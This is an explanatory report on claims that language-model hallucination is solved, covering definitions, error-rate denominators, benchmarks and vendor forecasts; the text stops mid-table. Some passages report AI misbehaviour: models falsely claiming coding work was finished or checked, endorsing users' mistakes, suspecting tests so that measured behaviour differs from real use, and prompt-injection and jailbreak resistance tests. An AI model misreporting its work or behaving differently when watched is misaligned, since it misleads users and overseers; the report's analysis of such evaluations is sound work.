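# Claims that hallucination in language models is solved or nearly eliminated, and how to judge them

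## Hallucination, abstention and three meanings of "solved"

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and draft professional work. Some of their output is fluent and specific but false. Researchers and companies call this hallucination, a term borrowed loosely from psychology.

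Companies now publish hallucination rates for their models. The Next Web (2026) reported, for example, that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Whether such a figure is close to "solved" depends on what the testers counted as a hallucination, which questions they asked, and how they treated those the model did not answer.

### Invented facts, invented sources and misreported sources

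A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The simplest kind is an invented fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund that supposedly trades in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots asked for context or said that it did not know.

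Other hallucinations concern sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries graded four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced credible-looking links to pages that did not exist, according to *European Broadcasting Union*, an article on the German news site heise. Press Gazette quotes an evaluator who observed that a made-up web address also implied a made-up EU goal and policy.

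Even when a cited source is real, it may not support the answer. Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, a German news programme, describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited did not describe it that way. In an answer about Elon Musk, Gemini added words to a quotation from a satirical Radio France segment and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

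A citation can be wrong because the source does not exist (a reference error) or because the source does not contain what is attributed to it (a content error). Readers can often catch a reference error by trying the link, but they have to read the source to catch a content error. Published figures do not always separate the two. The EBU found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, but that share includes claims that the cited page did not support, answers with no source, and sourcing claims that were wrong or unverifiable. An earlier BBC study came closer to isolating content errors. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles in that study were either altered or absent from the article.

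### Contradicting a document and contradicting the world

Researchers call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the text the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, which a model summarizes as saying that the agency rejected it. Anyone with the article can see the error. When the user supplies no text, the model relies on what it learned in training, and an unsupported statement is called extrinsic. The taxonomy's example is the claim that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, when no such animal ever existed.

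A model's answer can be true about the world but unfaithful to the document it was asked about. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a set of test questions with a scoring rule), Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, they count the answer as a hallucination, even though the games did take place in Paris. They also imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. If a user asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and it answers Tokyo, the answer is out of date, but they do not call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They treat truth about the world as a separate property, factuality.

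*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a factuality hallucination more broadly, as any output that makes a false claim, whatever the input, so the Tokyo answer qualifies. The broader definition makes sense when the question is whether people can rely on a system, because an outdated answer misleads them as surely as an invented one. The narrower definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contain. Bang and colleagues work around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist.

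The choice of definition affects any published hallucination rate. A test built on summaries of supplied documents doesn't measure errors in answers from memory, and a developer who uses the narrower definition can exclude out-of-date answers from the count. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that the definition chosen directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

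### How training and retrieval bear on an answer

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a model, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The corpus has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. Errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because these follow regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the corpus repeats it many times. Models have trouble with the long tail of facts that each appear rarely in training data and that people rarely ask about. A corpus also contains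 errors and ends at a certain date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes.

Post-training is further training to make the model useful and truthful. Developers show the model examples of good answers or reward the answers that people prefer, which reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training can also teach a model to decline to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on this behaviour, describes a method that replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trains the model on the result. Models trained this way decline more often, both when they should and when they should not. Post-training can also make a model less truthful. Training on facts that were missing from the pretraining corpus raises the risk of hallucination, rewarding agreeable answers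 makes a model more likely to endorse a user's mistake, and scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know" favour guessing.

Post-training can also disturb calibration, the agreement between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a set of answers, about 70% of them are correct. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, but post-trained models may be less so, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. Even a well-calibrated model can give false answers, for example by correctly assigning 10% to each of ten candidate dates and then stating one of them as though it were certain.

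Retrieval, which gives the model documents or search results to answer from, supplies facts that training missed or that changed afterwards. Bang and colleagues recommend it as a way to improve factuality, but add that someone may still need to inspect the result. Retrieval also changes the kind of mistake to look for, because the model can misreport the documents. The EBU's journalists found this in assistants whose prompts asked them to use a named broadcaster's material where possible. A search also can't find information that nobody has written down. Kalai and colleagues give unlisted birthdays as an example of questions that will stay unanswerable however good the search is.

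### Never wrong and always right

An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says the model does not know. Some responses are hard to classify. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstentions, in which a model says it cannot answer and then guesses, and evaluators have to decide how to score these. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions, uses a second language model as the judge. The judge is told to count expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question as abstentions, but not direct answers that lack sufficient caveats.

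A system that can abstain can be "never wrong" without being "always right". A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful program, which combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and otherwise says that it does not know. It would not hallucinate, but hardly anyone would want it in place of a chatbot. To be always right, a system would have to answer every question correctly, including those whose answers nobody can determine.

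Accuracy, the usual headline score, is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It counts abstentions as not correct, so it does not show how often a model is wrong. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The older model therefore scored two points higher on accuracy while giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model made far fewer errors without answering more questions correctly, so a lower error rate does not by itself show that a model has more knowledge.

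Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test that gave each of 57 models 200 made-up species names and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer for unknown species. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. gpt-5-nano did best, ahead of the larger gpt-5, which fits OpenAI's remark that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits. But every name was fake, so a program that always answered "NA" would have scored perfectly, which is why a test of abstention also needs answerable questions.

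Consumer AI assistants have rarely abstained. In the EBU study, which used the free versions in May and June 2025, the assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). In the BBC's earlier round, the refusal rate was 3%.

### Three things "solved" can mean

Taken literally, the claim that hallucination is solved means that a model never makes false statements. A single counterexample refutes this, and no finite test can prove it. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because a program that always abstains would satisfy it. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, since nobody can determine the answers to some real questions, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. These positions are consistent because a model can avoid hallucinating without being able to answer every question.

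"Solved" can also mean that the rate of false answers has fallen below a stated limit on a stated kind of query, such as below 1% on customers' questions about a product manual. Such a claim is testable, and for many purposes it may be all that a buyer needs. It uses an average-case standard, which judges a system by its mean performance over a set of queries, so the result depends on who chose the set. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The same assistants would have scored better overall if more of the questions had been like the World Cup one.

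A system's average error rate can be low even when its error rate on rare questions is high. If 98% of the questions put to a system concern common facts, of which it gets 1% wrong, and 2% concern rare facts, of which it gets half wrong, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or just under 2%. That figure is correct but of little help to someone whose work consists of questions about rare facts.

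A lawyer or a doctor might instead want "solved" to mean that every false statement comes with a usable warning, even on the hardest queries. The warning has to separate doubtful answers from sound ones, which a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes does not do. Calibration matters because a warning is only as reliable as the confidence estimate behind it. This is a worst-case standard, so an average over a sample cannot show that a system meets it. Testers have to search for failures, and even a long search that finds none leaves some doubt.

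OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on each standard, although they measure security rather than truthfulness. Astra resisted malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it read 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries. In another test, attackers try repeatedly to get the model to abandon its safety training, and it passes only if it resists every attempt. Two such scores can differ widely. A system that resists each of 1,000 independent attacks with probability 0.9979 has about a 12% chance (0.9979^1000) of resisting them all. In a revision to the card's section on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to a hallucination test in which no errors appear.

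### Questions to put to any claim

1. Who made the claim, about which system, and in which of the three senses of "solved"?
2. What did the claimant divide by what? A "hallucination rate" may be wrong answers as a share of all questions, of the questions the model attempted, or of all responses that were not correct.
3. How does the system do on long-tail facts, and over a long conversation rather than a single question?
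4. What turns up in court filings and other professional work, where somebody eventually checks the sources?
5. Did the model's training and tests reward it for guessing?
6. Do the mathematical proofs that hallucination cannot be eliminated apply to this system, and to this sense of "solved"?
7. Could any error rate justify the word, and if so, which sense of it does the evidence support?

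## What companies and researchers have claimed

Claims about hallucination range from an executive's remark in a television interview to figures in a product launch. To compare them, a reader needs to know who is speaking, which system they mean, what test they ran, what they compared the result with and what settings they used. Many claims leave out most of this, and those that don't include a test can't be checked, even if they are true.

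People can easily misidentify the system behind a chatbot's error. An Air Canada chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund and later had to compensate him. In a conference panel's discussion of the case in April 2024, one speaker said that Air Canada had given people "almost raw access to ChatGPT". But an airline spokesperson told Fortune that the chatbot did not use AI and that its technology predated generative models. If so, the case is not evidence of how often language models hallucinate.

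A product name can also cover several models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A hallucination rate measured on Fable alone would not cover those answers. According to a footnote in OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, the version of the comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that people use in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one OpenAI tested.

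Settings matter because a model can use more or less computation to answer a question. OpenAI's published scores for Astra are the highest it achieved at any level of effort, and the company ran the tests in its research environment or through its API. It warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ. Users who run Astra at lower effort may therefore see more errors than the launch page suggests.

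### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in New Delhi that it would take "a year and a half, two years" to get the hallucination problem to a much better place, and that people would then no longer talk about it. He was answering a question from Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, where a single hallucinated ingredient can make a dish inedible. O'Brien (2023) reported the answer in *Tech experts are starting to doubt*, and also quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said, "This isn't fixable."

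The two sides agreed more about how the models work than those quotations suggest. Bender described a language model as a system that repeatedly selects the most plausible next word. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said much the same and concluded that a model would sometimes get the next word wrong. They differed on whether reducing the error rate would be good enough. Bender expected that models tuned to be right more often would still fail, probably on obscure matters where readers would find errors harder to notice.

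That prediction fits the trouble models have with the long tail of rare facts. Bender also made the stronger claim that when a model's text is correct, this is "by chance". Nothing in pretraining marks a statement as true, but models could hardly be well calibrated if their correct answers were accidents in the ordinary sense.

Bender set no deadline when she said "This isn't fixable", so the passage of time alone cannot refute her. She also tied the statement to the uses that companies proposed for the technology, so it could be true even if some uses work well. Shane Orlick, president of the marketing-software company Jasper, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" for customers looking for ideas.

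Altman's forecast had a deadline of between December 2024 and June 2025. The sourcing problems that the European Broadcasting Union found date from the last two months of that period. In September 2025, OpenAI described hallucination as "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and as a fundamental challenge for all large language models, so people were clearly still talking about it. It is harder to tell whether the problem had reached a much better place, because Altman named no measure of improvement.

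Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, also predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. "Largely" has no agreed threshold, so someone defending the forecast could cite any big reduction as success. On an ordinary reading the forecast failed, since in late summer 2025 OpenAI still described hallucination as a fundamental challenge and consumer assistants still misreported the news.

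Asked at the April 2024 conference how long a solution would take, Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, answered "Within a year." He argued that models are surprisingly well calibrated before developers train them on human preferences and that this training undoes the calibration, so developers would only have to preserve it.

Hallucination had not been solved by the end of April 2025, although OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 support Habib's premise. His forecast omitted the need for developers to make a calibrated model express its doubt or abstain, and for users to accept a product that does so more often.

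Habib did not think hallucination had to be solved for the technology to be useful. He pointed out that search engines give people a list of links to judge for themselves, and that Perplexity, an AI search service, supplies citations. Links and citations help only when people open the sources and catch any content errors. Habib also wanted future models to propose "weird and novel" ideas, as long as something filtered them afterwards. This is a reason to tolerate false conjectures during research, but a weak reason to tolerate them in a finished answer.

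### Jensen Huang's change of position

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of its money from the chips that AI companies use. In a November 2024 interview at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, he said that users still had to decide whether an answer was hallucinated or sensible (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*). He wanted AI whose answers people could "largely trust", but thought this was several years away. In the meantime, he said, the industry had to keep increasing its computation.

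That forecast has a usable standard, although "largely" again leaves room for argument. Huang also said models would improve through pretraining, post-training and "thinking", in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Nvidia benefits from all three because each needs computing power, which is a reason to look for independent evidence but does not make the forecast wrong.

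Fifteen months later, in February 2026, Huang told CNBC, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." Shares in Meta, Amazon and Google, three of Nvidia's largest customers, had fallen on news that they planned to spend even more on AI infrastructure. Huang was defending that spending, and said that AI companies with twice the computing power could earn four times the revenue.

He named no model and cited no test, so most of the details needed to check the claim are missing. Taken literally, the claim is false. Seven months later, OpenAI was still reporting hallucinations in its newest model, and a developer has little reason to invent errors in its own products.

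The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* suggests, more charitably, that Huang meant hallucinations had become rare enough to be barely noticeable. The outlet objects that the difference between rare hallucinations and none matters, because if reliability were solved, companies could automate legal advice and medical diagnosis with little need for people to check the output. It also complains that nobody challenged him.

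The Decoder was right to insist on the difference, but its argument about automation goes too far. A system that never states a falsehood can still abstain on the questions a client or patient most needs answered, and then a person has to answer them. The Decoder also wrote that even OpenAI had admitted hallucinations would likely never go away, but OpenAI had argued in September 2025 that they are not inevitable.

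### OpenAI's claims for GPT-5

AI laboratories have generally claimed to have reduced hallucination. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the improvement by comparing the new model's rate of factual errors with those of its predecessors. The following month, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations, especially when reasoning, "but they still occur".

A relative reduction measures how much an error rate fell, not how many errors remain. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 75% of questions incorrectly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%, a relative reduction of 65%. The launch figures for GPT-6 Astra show a drop from 12.2% to 4.2%, a relative reduction of 66%. A headline could describe both as cutting hallucinations by about two thirds, but gpt-5-thinking-mini still answered about a quarter of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly. Because the tests differ, the remaining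 error rates cannot be compared with each other.

A developer can also report a large reduction in hallucination just by comparing its new model with a predecessor that guesses freely when unsure, as o4-mini did on SimpleQA.

### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it and published it again. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared copies of the page that an internet archive saved that afternoon. The hallucination rates listed for both models changed, and had changed back by the following evening.

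| Copy of the page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 7.4 points | 79% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. Astra looked better in relative terms in the temporary figures, although the gap in percentage points was slightly smaller.

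OpenAI also lowered the mathematics score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then raised it to 83%, while some revisions to health scores favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI would not tell Forlini why it had withdrawn the page, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made changes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such shifts are common in the last hours before a launch, when developers are still settling these details.

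OpenAI's explanation is plausible in general, but it does not account for the hallucination figures. Both rates fell in the same revision and later returned exactly to their original values, which looks more like a switch between two sets of results than the scatter of repeated runs. The explanation also makes the claim less precise, because a variation of two points hardly matters for a score near 50% but turns 4.2% into a range of about 2% to 6%. Astra did better than Sol in every version of the page, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

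The margin of error on the 4.2% rate depends on the number of test questions. With 500 questions, the rate would mean 21 errors, and chance in the selection of questions would give a margin of about 1.8 percentage points either way. With 5,000 questions, the margin would be about 0.6 points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, omits the number of test items and has "barely any details about the evaluation". They also said that a company can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get better scores, which helps its marketing.

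Chen proposed that companies say what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. OpenAI did something close to this in the system card's dated change log, where it recorded on 22 September that it had corrected Astra's health scores because of a misconfigured test. Readers can judge that correction without finding old copies of the page.

### What the Astra figure probably measures

The launch page lists 4.2% and 12.2% under "Alignment" as the "Internal hallucination benchmark". The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", on which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI also writes that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities and affordances (what it can do with the tools available to it).

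These are probably the same test. Sol's rate of 12.2% is 2.9 times Astra's 4.2%, which fits "three times less likely", whereas the temporary figures give a ratio of 4.7. Two different tests could still produce similar ratios. If they are the same test, the benchmark counts errors such as a model promising to watch a website overnight when it cannot. Such errors can do harm, but their frequency is weak evidence of how often Astra invents a birthday or a court case.

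The Next Web reported the figures simply as Astra's "hallucination rate", which readers would naturally take to cover every kind of false statement. The launch page gives no scores for Claude or Gemini models on this benchmark, so the figures do not show whether Astra hallucinates less than its competitors.

Two other tests in the system card concern what a model says about its own work. In one, OpenAI gave the models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have finished or checked something when they had not. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In the other, OpenAI set tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to acknowledge that it couldn't search. Both comparisons used the highest level of effort. The improvement over Sol is thus threefold, fourfold or tenfold,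 depending on the test. OpenAI ran these two tests without the standard instructions it gives its own products to discourage such behaviour, and it does not expect the coding results to match rates in everyday use.

OpenAI tested for ordinary factual errors using conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model, with identifying details removed. It measured how often a new response contained any factual error, which it calls the response-level hallucination rate, and how often the response repeated the flagged error. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at settings where the models answer quickly with little reasoning.

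OpenAI warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in everyday use because it selected conversations prone to hallucination. This selection can also account for part of a newer model's apparent improvement, since the test set consists of its predecessors' failures. Responses vary, so even the model that made a flagged mistake would not repeat it every time. How much this affects the comparison with Sol depends on how many of the flagged answers came from Sol. The measure also counts any error, so a long answer with one wrong date counts the same as a short answer that is entirely false.

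### The newest models

Anthropic has also reported improvement on its own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate evaluations of hallucinations about facts and about the input. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, which includes resisting false premises and pressure to back down. Like OpenAI in its comparison of Astra with Sol, Anthropic claims progress over its own previous models.

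Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the system card, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise with teams of biologists. The model brought in scientific literature with only a shallow connection to the problem, and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. Anthropic called it poorly calibrated about novelty. A test that counted only invented papers and false facts would miss most of these failures, although they could still mislead a researcher relying on the model.

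Help Net Security reported that both versions were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model answers more carefully when it suspects a test, its measured hallucination rate will be lower than the rate users experience.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* makes claims about professional work that could easily be mistaken for claims about hallucination. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments. To pass, a model has to find the relevant facts in source documents, apply them to a detailed brief and produce accurate work that meets every requirement. A model can fail by inventing a fact, overlooking a document or ignoring part of the brief, so the pass rate cannot be converted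 into a hallucination rate unless somebody sorts the failures by cause. OpenAI also reports a higher score for Astra for Law, a separate configuration for lawyers, so a buyer would need to know which of the two products a score describes.

### Lamini's claim to banish hallucination

Some researchers have claimed to do more than reduce hallucination. In 2024 Lamini, an American start-up that helped companies customise language models, published the paper *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*. Lamini's researchers argued that models hallucinate because ordinary training stops before they have learned individual facts exactly. Training on a huge corpus teaches a model general patterns well, but leaves it with only a rough impression of a date or product code that appears once or twice.

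As a remedy, Lamini added a very large collection of small trainable modules, which it called memory experts. The system selects the relevant modules for each question. In the company's commercial version, memory tuning, developers train the modules on a customer's facts until the model makes almost no errors on them. As evidence, the researchers showed that a model with memory experts could memorise large sets of random numbers.

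Random numbers are a good test of storage because the model can't guess them from a pattern. The experiment supports the claim that a network can learn arbitrary facts exactly, which is useful to a company with a fixed product catalogue. It does not show what the model does when a customer asks about a product outside the catalogue. The model would then have to detect that it had never learned the answer and abstain, and perfect recall of the training set does not guarantee that it would. The company would also have to retrain the modules whenever a price or specification changed.

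Lamini also described gains for its customers, but a vendor's account of its own clients is not an independent test. A stronger test would mix questions about facts in the training set with similar questions about facts left out of it, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately for each group. An outside evaluator would have to choose the omitted facts so that Lamini could not train the modules on them beforehand.

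## Recomputing a published hallucination rate

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and testers disagree about what to put on the bottom. Suppose a model answers C questions correctly, gets W wrong and declines A. Three rates share the same W:

- Errors per question = W / (C + W + A)
- Errors per attempt = W / (C + W)
- Errors per miss = W / (W + A)

A hypothetical model answers 57 of 100 questions correctly, answers 37 incorrectly and declines 6. Its hallucination rate could be reported in a headline as 37% of all questions, 39% of the questions it attempted (37 of 94) or 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly (37 of 43).

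An organisation can use errors per question to estimate how many false answers to expect from a batch of queries. Someone who has just received an answer can use errors per attempt to estimate how likely it is to be false. Errors per miss measure how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to get a question right. A rate of 86% means that it usually answers wrongly in those cases, not that 86% of its answers are false.

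The choice of denominator can change a comparison considerably. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate was about a third of o4-mini's, whether measured over all questions or only over those the model didn't answer correctly. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong and o4-mini got 76% wrong.

A reader can convert between errors per miss and errors per question if the tester also publishes accuracy. Errors per question equal the share of questions the model did not get right multiplied by its errors per miss. For the invented model, that is 43% × 86%, or 37%.

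### What abstaining does to each rate

A model can lower every one of these rates by declining more questions. The table compares the invented model with three variants.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors per question | Errors per attempt | Errors per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 37 | 6 | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Cautious | 52 | 22 | 26 | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| Coin-toss (average result) | 28.5 | 18.5 | 53 | 18.5% | 39% | 26% |
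| Better informed | 80 | 17 | 3 | 17% | 18% | 85% |

The cautious model withholds its 20 lowest-confidence answers. Fifteen of them were wrong, so all three rates fall. The other five were right, so its accuracy drops from 57% to 52%.

The coin-toss model withholds half of its answers at random, and so loses half of its correct ones. Its errors per miss still fall from 86% to 26%, well below the cautious model's 46%. Its errors per attempt stay at 39%, because it withholds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. A fall in errors per miss therefore does not show that a model has become better at recognising its own mistakes.

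The model with more knowledge makes fewer than half as many errors as the original because it answers more questions correctly. When it lacks the answer, it still nearly always guesses instead of declining to answer, so its errors per miss barely change.

A model that answered only ten of the questions, all correctly, would score zero on all three rates, so a hallucination rate means little without an accuracy figure.

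### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses errors per miss as the hallucination rate in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the documentation for the programming language Python was last modified, because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of the language. The developers also tried the questions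 on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough.

The model under test gets no documents or search tool. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second language model grades the response against a reference answer, using four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that says the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

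Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of questions a model answered incorrectly by the number it answered incorrectly, answered partially correctly or did not attempt. Partially correct answers therefore count in the denominator but not the numerator.

Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Partial answers and abstentions add nothing. Scores range from −100 for a model that gets everything wrong to +100 for one that gets everything right, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0. The original invented model would score 20, the cautious one 30, the coin-toss one 10 and the better-informed one 63. Random abstention therefore lowers the index here, although it improves the rate of errors per miss.

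The index has its own weakness, which is that a model that declined every question would score 0, enough to place fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. A model with 50% right and 50% wrong would then score 25 and rank above one that declined every question.

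The index is accuracy minus errors per question, so a reader can find errors per question by subtracting the index from the accuracy.

### A year of results

At the launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. It answered 36% of questions correctly, fewer than GPT-5 at high effort (39%), but when GPT-5 didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 31 for Claude.

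Gemini 3 Pro took the lead that month with an index of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was 53%, 14 points above the previous best, but of the questions it did not get right, it answered 88% incorrectly instead of declining to answer, the same rate as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. It resembled the better-informed model in the table because it was much more accurate than its predecessors but just as likely to guess.

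The next Gemini model changed in the opposite direction. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 with 55% accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro at 16 with 56% accuracy. Subtracting each score from the accuracy gives 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for the newer model and 40 for the older one. The newer model's accuracy was no higher, so it must have replaced wrong answers with abstentions or partial answers. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, which agrees with this calculation.

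OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, at 57%, only one point above Gemini 3 Pro's. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed that month was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Accuracy rose faster over the summer. In August, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 with 65% accuracy and an index of 43, which implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's errors per miss were 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher. Astra missed fewer questions and answered a smaller share of those wrongly, so it must have given at least 40% fewer wrong answers than Sol. This independently supports OpenAI's claim that Astra hallucinates less. The 51% and 92% rates are far higher than those from OpenAI's internal test, so a percentage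 means little without details of the test behind it.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which it says has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published from the first version. It also corrected faulty or ambiguous questions and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

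Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released to a limited group in November 2026, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an index of 54. Its hallucination rate is 11%. Its accuracy, a, can be calculated from these two figures by solving a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54, which gives 59%. The model therefore answered just under 5% of all questions wrongly.

| Model | Date of listing | Version | Accuracy | Index | Errors per question | Errors per miss |
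|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 | 53% | 13 | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 1 | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
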